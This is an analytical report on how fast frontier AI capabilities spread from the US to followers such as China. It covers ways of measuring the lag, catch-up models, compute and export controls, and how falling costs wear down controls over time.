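# How fast frontier AI capabilities spread across countries and what that means for nonproliferation

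## What spreads between countries and how a lag is measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, nearly all in the United States, build them, and companies elsewhere, mainly in China, produce models of similar ability some time later. Some of these abilities, such as finding ways to break into computers, could do serious harm. Governments have therefore turned towards nonproliferation policy, which aims to keep dangerous capabilities from reaching more states or non-state groups. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.

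What such controls can achieve depends on how long other countries would take to follow without them. A control that doubles a twenty-year delay gives the government twenty more years, enough to negotiate a treaty or build defences from nothing. If the delay was five months, doubling it adds only five more, so whatever the government hopes to do with the time has to be nearly ready at the start. For AI, the delay can be months or decades, because the term covers several things that spread at different speeds.

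### Training, running, weights and compute

Developers train a model by having a computer process an enormous amount of text and other data and repeatedly adjust billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. When training ends, the weights are stored in a file. Anyone who has that file and enough suitable chips can load the weights and run the model without repeating the training.

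The file containing a model's weights is easy to move. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But running the model takes far more working memory than a home computer has.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to develop and run AI models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, divides a developer's compute among serving customers, research that produces stronger models, and research that makes models safer. All three draw on the same chips, so a company that is busy serving users has less compute left for building its next model. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says a compute shortage makes it harder to run experiments, carry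 out bigger training runs and serve many users. In 2025 the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

### Three things that spread

Building a frontier model takes compute, skilled people, data and extensive know-how, and very few countries have come close to doing it. By Epoch AI's measure, American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average.

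A model's weights can spread in an afternoon. If the developer publishes them (an open-weight model) or a thief copies them, the delay is the time a download takes. The new holder gets one model at one level of capability, without the ability to make a better one, and its usefulness depends on the hardware available. The hardware limit weakens with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

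Use of AI across an economy is a separate measure, since a country can use AI widely without building it. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), an account of Stanford University's AI Index, puts adoption of generative AI at 53% of the population, a faster spread than that of the personal computer or the internet. In Singapore, which has no frontier developer, adoption is 61%. The number of users is a poor measure of how much work the systems do. Economic historians distinguish the adoption lag, the years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, from the intensity of use, which is how widely the country uses it after that.

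Using AI more intensively takes more compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that comparing the best model on each side misses the larger American advantage, the total number of advanced chips available to run models. It also predicted that China would match American models during 2025. By Epoch AI's scores, it did not, but the argument about chips does not depend on that forecast.

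Students of nuclear weapons have met a similar problem, since states that obtained the technology often failed to make use of it. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, splits the process into four stages:

- Diffusion: new users gain access to the technology. Export controls, sabotage and computer security can limit this.
- Adoption: users put it into production or widespread use. They may lack the skills, money or industrial base.
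- Integration: they alter their existing systems to incorporate it. Poor governance or weak motivation can stop them here.
- Stabilization: other parties act to contain or reverse the spread, for instance through arms control.

Montgomery's main case is A.Q. Khan, who took centrifuge plans from the European nuclear fuel consortium Urenco to Pakistan and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan's drawings were incomplete and showed a design that Urenco had already abandoned, and he lacked the designers' unwritten knowledge of why they had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while simpler home-grown programmes took an average of two.

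The same stages apply to AI. One large difference is that a weights file is a finished product that performs the same for whoever runs it, whereas Khan's drawings left most of the work still to be done. Publishing a model's weights therefore completes diffusion and much of adoption. Integration still takes effort, because an army or a hospital system has to reorganise around the model. Montgomery's wider conclusion, that emerging technologies will probably have little net effect on proliferation, concerns the spread of nuclear weapons, and it would be a stretch to read it as a forecast about AI models.

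### Lag, capability gap and catch-up time

The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached by a given date, usually counting only publicly released models. The leader is the country or developer at the frontier, and a follower is one behind it. When people say a follower is "six months behind", they may mean any of three quantities.

The lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. It depends only on past events, so one can work it out from release dates. The capability gap is the difference between their measured capabilities on a given date, in points on some scale. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability if the leader stopped advancing. It depends on the follower's future progress, so nobody can observe it directly.

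Measuring the first two takes a common scale. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, built on a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Benchmarks are standard tests for AI models, and different models have sat different ones, rather like students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the solution. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

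1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A statistical procedure then finds the values that best fit all the known results together. On ARC-AGI, a reasoning test with a difficulty of 145.4, the expected score is 48% for a model at 145 and 72% for one at 150.

The index's zero point and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scales all other scores relative to these two. As a rough guide, five points corresponded to about a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured in human working time, when the index launched, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

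For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 in the results Epoch AI published in late May. The first American model to score above that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. The lag between the two release dates is five months.

Dividing the capability gap by the frontier's rate of progress gives roughly the same estimate of the lag. On the day Kimi K2.6 came out, the best American model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7, which makes the gap 6.1 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, it takes 0.44 of a year, or 5.3 months, to rise 6.1 points.

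The agreement is partly luck. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so old scores move. By 1 September 2026 Kimi K2.6 had slipped to 151.0 and GPT-5.4 Pro had risen to 158.6. The lag by release dates stayed at five months, while the route through the gap now gave six and a half. Other reasonable rules, applied to the same September scores, spread the answer further:

| Rule for placing Kimi K2.6 (151.0, 20 April 2026) | Point of comparison | Months behind |
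|---|---|---|
| First US model above it by more than the margins of error | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 4.3 |
| First US model with a higher score | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |
| Last frontier model that it outscored | GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | 6.4 |
| Capability gap divided by 14 points a year | GPT-5.4 Pro, 7.6 points ahead | 6.5 |
| Date when the fitted frontier trend passed 151.0 | about 31 August 2025 | 7.6 |

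The last figure is the highest because American releases in the autumn of 2025 fell somewhat below their own trend line. None of these rules is wrong, but a claim that the lag has fallen from seven months to five means little unless both numbers come from the same rule. Epoch AI's average for open-weight models in early 2026, for example, rises from four months to six when the rule requires a strictly higher score instead of a statistical tie.

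The gap also changes more abruptly than the lag. Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which has a September score of 161.7. That release widened the gap from 7.6 points to 10.7, which converts to about nine months, while the lag grew by only three days. At other times the two measures are close. Kimi K3, at 157.3, came out 4.4 months after the first American model to exceed that score, and its gap of 5.2 points to the leading public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, also converts to 4.4 months.

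All of these figures are probably too low. Epoch AI warns that makers of open-weight models seem to tune them harder for public benchmarks, and the index leaves out models that leading companies keep to themselves. On 24 February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its staff access to a version of Mythos Preview, six weeks before it announced the model.

Catch-up time is harder, and for policy it is often the quantity that matters. One might expect a follower five months behind to need five months. Gan's model shows why it could need longer. The follower advances in two ways: by its own research, at speed a, and by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes a fixed share d of the gap G each month. Its total speed is a + dG. While the leader keeps moving, there is always something new to pick up. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks, the borrowing shrinks with it, and in the end only the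 follower's own research is left. With constant a and d, the follower draws level after

(1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a) months,

while the lag of a follower that had been keeping pace is G/(a + dG). If nothing is borrowed the two are equal. If borrowing supplies 80% of the follower's progress, a lag of six months becomes a catch-up time of twelve.

Gan takes those two durations from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and works backwards to the share of borrowing they imply, so the calculation is not evidence that Chinese developers would need a year. The result can also reverse in the fuller version of the model, where compute grows and better models speed up research. There, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because the same progress takes less time.

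In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a "backward-looking" from a "forward-looking" gap and uses actual scores to project when Chinese models would reach the estimated level of Mythos Preview. The trend of the best Chinese models gives March 2027, and Moonshot's own trend gives December 2026. These dates are five to eight months after the release of Kimi K3. But the projection assumes that Chinese developers keep progressing at their current speed, with American models to learn from. As tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, anyone who wants American companies to slow down needs to know how large the gap would be after a slowdown, which depends on how much of China's progress is home-grown.

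### What a control is for

People often discuss AI nonproliferation without distinguishing between three aims, and the same lag can be long enough for one aim but too short to help with another.

Terrorists or criminals can do damage with last year's model if it is good enough, however far the frontier has moved on, so denying them a capability means keeping them below a fixed threshold. Such groups are unlikely to train a frontier model themselves. The relevant lag therefore runs from the first model with the dangerous capability to the first weights, from any country, that they can download and afford to run. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Its overall cyber capabilities matched those of the closed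 frontier six or seven months earlier. Once such weights are released, they can't realistically be recalled, so the lag helps only if defenders used it to prepare.

Denying a capability to a rival state is also about a fixed level of capability, but the state has its own engineers, money, spies and data centres. Keeping weights secret is not enough, because the state can train its own model. The control has to hold for as long as the capability would be dangerous in that state's hands, which could be a very long time, so a lag of some months is close to failure.

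Keeping a lead is less demanding than preventing a capability from spreading, because the rival may acquire every capability as long as it does so later. A lag of five months that recurs with each generation of models might be enough. But the lead also has to be useful while it lasts, which depends on how much computing power a country has as well as how good its models are. A country with many more chips can run many more copies of a model, and run them faster, even if the best models on each side are nearly equal. Chip controls might therefore preserve this kind of lead without hindering a criminal who needs only one downloaded model and a rented server.

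## Why knowledge is hard to keep and why copying still takes time

While one company is using a chip, no other company can use it, but a weights file can be on a thousand servers at once. Romer (1990) used this difference in *Endogenous Technological Change* to explain why economies keep growing. The same difference helps show which parts of AI a government can hope to withhold from a rival.

### Rival goods and excludable goods

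A good is rival if one person's use of it gets in the way of another's. It is excludable if its owner can stop other people from using it. Rivalry depends only on the nature of the good, while excludability also depends on the law and the means of enforcing it. The code of a computer program is nonrival, but copyright or encryption can make it excludable. A parking space at a shopping centre is rival because only one car fits, but it is not excludable because guarding it would cost more than it is worth.

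Romer contrasts the design for a new product with the ability to add. Anyone with a photocopier or a disk drive can copy a design for a trivial fraction of what it cost to create. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, and each can only be in one place at a time. A person's skills are also lost when they die, while a blueprint or a piece of software remains.

Nonrival inputs change the arithmetic of production. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs another factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design. Now suppose that 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a 30-megabyte drive. A firm that doubles everything, design work included, makes 200,000 of the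 better drives and triples the storage it sells. If A stands for the nonrival inputs, X for the rival ones and F for output, then for any λ above 1

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X), but F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

The inequality means that returns are increasing, so doubling all the inputs more than doubles the output. It also means that if competition pushed the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, the revenue would cover the factory and the wages but leave nothing to pay for the design. Firms therefore pay for design work only if they can keep competitors from using it, at least for a while.

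AI developers are in the same position. Training a model is very expensive and copying its weights costs almost nothing, so a developer would struggle to earn back the cost of training if rivals could sell the same model from the first day. This gives developers their own reason to guard weights, whatever governments want. But that reason lasts only as long as the model earns money, and a model that is obsolete as a product can still be dangerous if misused.

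Even good protection is partial. In Romer's example, a patent on a widget stops others from making widgets, but other inventors can still read the patent application and learn something that helps them design a "wodget". The patent covers the design's use in production but not in research. Similarly, keeping weights secret protects the finished model, but competitors can still learn from what the developer publishes and from how the model behaves.

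### Which parts of AI a country can withhold

Applied to AI, the two distinctions give roughly this:

| Input or output | Rival? | How the holder excludes others | How exclusion fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | No | Secrecy | Publication; staff who leave |
| Data | No | Keeping the collection private | One leaked copy |
| Model weights | No | Secure storage, with customers seeing only outputs | Theft; open release |
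| Skilled people | Yes | Employment contracts, visa rules | They change employers |
| Chips | Yes | Physical possession | Smuggling; renting through the cloud |
| Electricity | Yes | Control of the supply | A rival generates its own |

Two of these rows need qualification. An engineer's time is rival, but much of what the engineer knows is not, since an engineer can explain a technique to a new employer without forgetting it. Electricity is about as excludable as a good can be, but the United States has no way to deny it to China short of sabotage. Excludability therefore helps nonproliferation only when the country that wants the control is the one that can exclude others.

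Chips come closest to meeting this condition. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a widely discussed paper, uses that fact to argue for regulating AI through compute. It rates the inputs and outputs of AI training on how easily a regulator could detect, withhold and measure them, and on how few suppliers make them. Compute scored high on all four. Data, skilled people and trained models scored medium on how easily a regulator could withhold them, and algorithms scored low. The paper compares compute to uranium, a physical material that is hard to produce and that inspectors can track, whereas knowledge of nuclear physics has spread.

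### Testing the case for compute

The argument holds only if compute matters a great deal, as it does at the frontier. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable training runs doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Computing power per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so developers got much of the increase by spending more. They spent more because larger runs reliably produced better models.

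This holds less well below the frontier. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4. Running one copy of a large trained model may take only a few dozen chips. As algorithms improve, reaching a given level of capability also takes less compute each year. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and also that focusing on deep learning, which uses unusually large amounts of compute, biases their analysis towards compute. So the premise supports trying to keep a lead much better than it supports trying to keep everybody below a fixed threshold.

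Large data centres are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes, and needs cooling equipment and a grid connection large enough to support it. Satellite images can reveal the building but not whether the computers inside are training a frontier model or processing payroll, and most large data centres hold general-purpose machines. A determined government could also build underground, at extra cost, and if developers learned to split a training run efficiently among many small sites, those sites would be harder to detect.

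Excludability has a bigger weakness. Whoever holds a chip can cut off anyone else's access to it, but after an export sale the holder is the buyer. The exporting government can refuse the sale but has very little control afterwards. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues were already describing smuggling, purchases of uncontrolled chips and cloud rental as ways around the American rules. One remedy they explore is a chip that stops working, or slows down, unless a regulator renews its licence. This would extend the exporter's control past the sale, but it would also give every data centre a shutdown mechanism that hackers could try to exploit.

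Compute is easy to measure in that chips have published speeds and an inspector can count them, but compute is only an input. Two countries with identical chips can have models of very different ability if one has better algorithms, and the same chips will be able to do more next year as algorithms improve.

The last premise is that few firms make the necessary hardware. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips. It printed their finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics chips in data centres. Because there are so few suppliers, a handful of governments acting together can cut off a buyer. But cutting off a buyer also gives it the best reason to build a separate supply chain. Sastry and colleagues expected this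 to be extremely hard for China but not impossible, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. In the meantime, a restricted buyer can link together larger numbers of weaker chips.

On these premises, compute is a better place to apply controls than any of the alternatives, mostly because the alternatives are bad. This is a reason to expect chip controls to slow a rival for some years, but whether the delay will be long enough to be useful depends on how quickly the rival can use everything the controls don't restrict.

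### Why followers don't catch up at once

Although knowledge is nonrival and leaks, the early history of large language models suggests that competent followers can still lag behind the leader because they lack the compute to use it. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a public paper, but Sastry and colleagues report that the first groups to replicate it either had plenty of compute or received large grants from those who did.

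Copying takes time not only because it requires money and chips, but also because part of what an engineering team knows is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down and perhaps nobody could. The centrifuge drawings Khan stole didn't include the designers' reasons for choosing their materials, and Pakistan spent years working them out. In Romer's terms, this knowledge is like the ability to add. It is attached to a person, and the second person has to work almost as hard to learn it as the first did.

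The knowledge that does get written down is useful only to readers who are prepared for it. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows about the subject. The paper cites an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. It also cites findings that firms that do their own research and development make better use of other people's.

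A single well-read employee can't give a whole organisation this capacity, because colleagues need enough background to understand what the employee brings them. The capacity is also cumulative. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm that neglects a field early may shut itself out later because it can no longer tell which developments matter. This is a serious obstacle for a country starting from nothing, but much less of one for China, whose developers have been training large models for years.

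*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) treats the same delay as a cost. In its model, followers gain on the leaders because copying is cheaper than inventing, but only over some range. Copying tends to get more expensive as a follower catches up, and the follower's growth slows. This is presumably because followers copy the easy things first. In AI, a newcomer can download a good open-weight model in an afternoon, while a company a few months behind the frontier needs the techniques that the leaders are trying to hide.

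### The catch-up equation

The standard equation for this process comes from Nelson and Phelps (1966), *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, and began with farming. They noted that better-educated American farmers adopted productive new techniques earlier. They thought these farmers could judge from journals and official advice which techniques would be profitable, while less educated farmers sensibly waited until they had seen a technique work for someone else.

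They wrote this down in two ways. Let T be the best technology known and A the technology in use. In the simpler version, practice trails knowledge by a fixed time w, which is shorter where people are better educated:

A(t) = T(t − w).

Nelson and Phelps found this unsatisfactory, because people should adopt faster when there is more to gain. In their preferred version the follower closes a share c of the gap each year, and education raises c:

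dA/dt = c(T − A).

If the frontier grows at a steady rate g, the relative gap (T − A)/A settles at g/c. The follower then grows exactly as fast as the leader, but at a lower level. It reaches each level (1/g) × ln(1 + g/c) later than the leader did.

In an invented example, a follower closes 20% of its gap with the leader each year. If the frontier grows by 10% a year, the follower settles at two-thirds of the leader's level, 4.1 years behind. If the frontier grows by 20% a year, the follower settles at half the leader's level but is only 3.5 years behind. Faster frontier growth therefore widens the gap in capability but shortens the lag in years. Because AI is moving so fast, short lags don't prove that followers have become unusually good at copying.

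The two versions also differ in what happens if the leader stops. With a fixed delay of w, the follower catches up exactly w later, whereas with proportional catch-up, the gap shrinks by the same share every year and never quite closes. A follower that waits for the leader to publish its weights on a regular schedule resembles the fixed-delay version, while one that has to work out the leader's methods is probably closer to the proportional version. Measured lags alone aren't enough to distinguish the two, since both versions produce a steady lag while the leader keeps advancing.

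### Adding the follower's own research

A follower that only copied could never overtake. Gan's model, with own research at speed a and diffusion that closes a share d of the gap G each month, adds the missing term. While the leader stands still,

dG/dt = −a − dG, so G(t) = (G₀ + a/d)e^(−dt) − a/d,

where G₀ is the gap at the halt. Setting G(t) to zero gives Gan's formula for the catch-up time, which is infinite if the follower does no research of its own, as in Nelson and Phelps. If the leader slows to a speed v instead of halting, the gap drifts towards (v − a)/d, so the follower eventually overtakes only a leader that moves more slowly than the follower's own research.

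The version that Gan uses for the main results lets research speed up over time:

follower's speed = a × e^(kt) × 10^B + d × (F − B).

F is the leader's capability and B is the follower's, on a scale where 0 is an AI that automates machine learning engineering and 1 is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The factor e^(kt) represents growing compute, with k set so that research capacity doubles every year. The factor 10^B represents AI's contribution to research, which makes research ten times faster at B = 1 than at B = 0. The diffusion term is zero if the follower gets ahead.

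At the start the leader is at 0 and the follower at −0.058, six months behind. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap a month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Solving the equation for a leader that halts at that moment gives the following path:

| Months since the leader halted | Share of the original gap left | Own research, % of original gap a month | Diffusion, % of original gap a month | Diffusion's share of progress |
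|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.4 | 10.6 | 81% |
| 3 | 66% | 3.0 | 7.0 | 70% |
| 6 | 39% | 3.7 | 4.2 | 53% |
| 9 | 18% | 4.5 | 1.9 | 29% |
| 12 | 0% | 5.5 | 0 | 0% |

The follower closes over 60% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest, because less and less is left to borrow. Its own research more than doubles during the year, but its total speed still falls by more than half. If copying also became harder towards the end, as Barro and Sala-i-Martin's work suggests, the last part of the gap would take even longer to close.

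### What is assumed and what follows

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan chose a and d to reproduce them. The growth rate of compute and the returns to research compute are also assumptions. The 81% and 10.6% figures follow from these inputs, and nobody has measured either in a real AI developer.

Estimates of diffusion's share of the follower's progress are also sensitive to the lag. In the simpler version with constant speeds and a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. Measured lags can differ by two or three months depending on the rule used, so they don't support a confident estimate of the share.

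The calibration also implies that the follower's own research is very weak, because it supplies only 19% of the follower's progress. Gan calculates that this research is equivalent to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. That might describe a small company, but it would be odd for a country with several serious developers. Gan therefore also models a stronger follower that is still six months behind. The compute column in the table below applies Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute.

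| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Own research speed, relative to the leader's | Diffusion's share of initial progress | Catch-up time after a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months |
| about 8% | 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months |
| about 18% | 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 50% | 0.71 | none | 6.0 months |
| 100% | 1.00 | none | 4.4 months |

In the last row, the catch-up time is shorter than the lag because the follower covers the same ground as the leader with today's compute, which is more than the leader had at the time. Unlike the 12 months, the 4.4 months is calculated only from the six-month lag, equal compute and the assumed growth in research capacity, so it doesn't depend on the AI Futures Project's catch-up estimate. Any diffusion would shorten it further.

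The equation is useful for nonproliferation because it separates two things a government might try to reduce. Gan treats chip controls as a cut in the follower's own research, and better secrecy about algorithms as a cut in diffusion. In the 12-month case, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time to 13.5 months, while halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9 months. Both gains are modest for what would be drastic interventions. Secrecy looks more promising, mainly because the calibration makes the follower rely heavily on diffusion.

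This may understate what chip controls could do, because the equation assumes that a follower with fewer chips borrows just as well as before. Cohen and Levinthal argue that borrowing depends on doing one's own research, and an AI developer that reads about a new training method still needs chips to test it. If losing chips cut both own research and borrowing by a quarter, the catch-up time in the constant-speed version would rise from 12 months to 16, compared with 13.8 if only own research fell. Which estimate is closer depends on how much of the borrowing requires experiments and how much only requires downloading a file.

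## How falling costs wear down a fixed control

Gan's model compares a follower with a leader that keeps advancing. A government that wants to keep one particular ability from criminals or a hostile state has a different problem, because that ability gets cheaper to acquire every year while the rule restricting it stays the same. Even a rule that multiplies the price by ten eventually becomes ineffective as the underlying price falls.

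### Why old capabilities get cheaper and new ones dearer

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023). The same paper also reports that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

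Some of the saving has come from better chips, but more has come from better algorithms. In image recognition, they halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months. But an algorithm only lowers other people's costs if they learn of it, and the leading developers now publish much less. OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, such advances now reach others through leaks, staff who change jobs, or independent discovery.

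They write the relationship as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money invested in training compute, f_h turns dollars into computing operations, f_a turns operations into performance, and p is the performance of the finished model. Both functions improve over time. The same money therefore buys a better model each year, and a model of the same quality needs less money.

The best models still get more expensive because leading developers put their savings, and a lot of new money, into larger models. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), a set of projections from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives doubling times of 2.1 years for computing power per dollar, 8.4 months for the efficiency of language-model algorithms, and ten months for spending on the largest training runs. These equal yearly multiples of about 1.4, 2.7 and 2.3, which together raise the effective compute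 behind a frontier model about 8.6-fold a year. Someone reproducing last year's model benefits from the better chips and algorithms without having to match the spending, so the cost falls about 3.7-fold a year.

Spending at the frontier has kept rising since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Those totals include the cost of serving customers as well as training.

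### The access effect and the performance effect

As the price of a given level of performance falls, more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer, including the leader, can also do more with the same budget, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose a new capability costs $1 billion to train, and three developers have training budgets of $1 billion, $50 million and $1 million. If costs fall 3.7-fold a year, the developer with $50 million gets the capability after about 2.3 years and the one with $1 million after just over 5. But when the $50 million developer gets it, the leader can use its unchanged budget to buy training that would have cost $20 billion at the start. The leader is still 2.3 years ahead, and it will probably be the first to discover any new abilities that appear at that level, including dangerous ones.

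In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) uses the same reasoning to play down the threat that open-weight models pose to the leading companies. He points out that frontier models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This is a fair point about competition for customers, and it also applies to a government that wants to keep a lead, but it doesn't help a government trying to keep terrorists below a fixed threshold.

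Even a lead can wear away if further progress is useful only up to a point. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders almost nothing to gain and let everyone else catch up. But in a direct contest such as high-speed trading, a very small advantage can still be worth a lot. An agreed pause works like a limit that the leaders impose on themselves. They stop advancing, but chips and algorithms may keep improving, and Pilz and colleagues warn that a long pause would gradually allow more developers to build the dangerous model.

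The basic model assumes that every developer's budget stays constant, that all developers share the same algorithms and chip prices, and that each can use only the models it trains. In practice, the leading developers have increased their budgets much faster than others have and keep their best methods private, which widens their lead. The last assumption overstates that lead, because when a developer publishes its weights, everyone else can use the model without paying to train one.

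### From falling costs to a failing regime

The access effect also creates a budget problem for whoever enforces the rules. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, explains this with an economic framework in which each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once somebody has demonstrated the capability at the frontier, the cost tends to fall, so more actors find it worth acquiring. The government is prepared to tolerate access for only some of them. As the gap grows between the number who want the capability and the number allowed to have it, enforcement becomes a bigger job and may eventually be more than the government can sustain.

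This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that each tenfold fall in cost multiplies the number of interested actors by five. Suppose also that the government tolerates four of them having the capability, and that keeping it from each of the others costs $5 million a year. The control in the last two columns multiplies the cost of acquisition by ten.

| Cost without the control | Interested actors, no control | Enforcement bill a year | Interested actors, with control | Enforcement bill a year |
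|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4 | none | about 1 | none |
| $100 million | 20 | $80 million | 4 | none |
| $10 million | 100 | $480 million | 20 | $80 million |
| $1 million | 500 | $2.5 billion | 100 | $480 million |

The control's only effect is to delay every number by one row. When the underlying cost reaches $100 million, the control deters the 16 actors who would have paid $100 million but not $1 billion. The other four continue and pay more. Sytsma makes the same point about actors near the margin of adoption, and it matters for the choice of target. A government that expects AI to decide its next war is unlikely to be near that margin, but a criminal gang seeking profit may well be.

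The government's bill doesn't have to keep growing. If costs stopped falling at $10 million, or if only a few dozen groups in the world wanted the capability at any price, the government in the example could probably accept the result. In Sytsma's framework, a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them, so cheaper technology alone does not make a regime fail.

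Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Customer checks by cloud companies might qualify. Pilz and colleagues thought a small number of cloud providers probably owned a large share of AI compute, and suggested that these companies verify their customers' identities. A government would then deal with a handful of firms instead of hundreds of potential users. The checks wouldn't catch anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

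Sytsma describes controls on acquisition as providing a limited window of time, which governments should use for safeguards and defences. The framework is stylised, and the length of the window depends on how fast the cost is falling.

### How long a control lasts

Suppose a capability costs C today, the cost falls by a factor of g each year, and some actor can afford to pay B. Without a control, the actor gets the capability when C/g^t = B, which is after

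t = ln(C/B) / ln g years.

A control that multiplies the cost by m changes this to ln(mC/B) / ln g. The difference between the two is the time bought:

ln m / ln g.

The delay doesn't depend on C or B, so the control delays a rich actor and a poor one equally, provided that neither could afford the capability at the start. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the penalty, raising the penalty from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the delay, and a hundredfold penalty would be extremely hard for the government to enforce.

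| Yearly fall in cost | What the rate describes | Months bought if cost doubles | Months bought if cost rises tenfold | Months bought if cost rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Reaching a given benchmark score | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| 3.7-fold | Training, with better chips and algorithms | 6 | 21 | 42 |
| 3-fold | Training, at a slightly more cautious rate | 8 | 25 | 50 |
| 2.7-fold | Training, with better algorithms only | 8 | 28 | 56 |

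The 13-fold figure comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI that tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing. In their example, it cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 for OpenAI's o3 to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok puts that fall at roughly 725-fold, whereas the average rate of 13-fold a year would have given only about 47-fold in 18 months.

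Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, an earlier analysis, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year, and cites other work that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. A control that raised costs tenfold would last four months if prices fell 900-fold a year, and about two years if they fell 3.2-fold.

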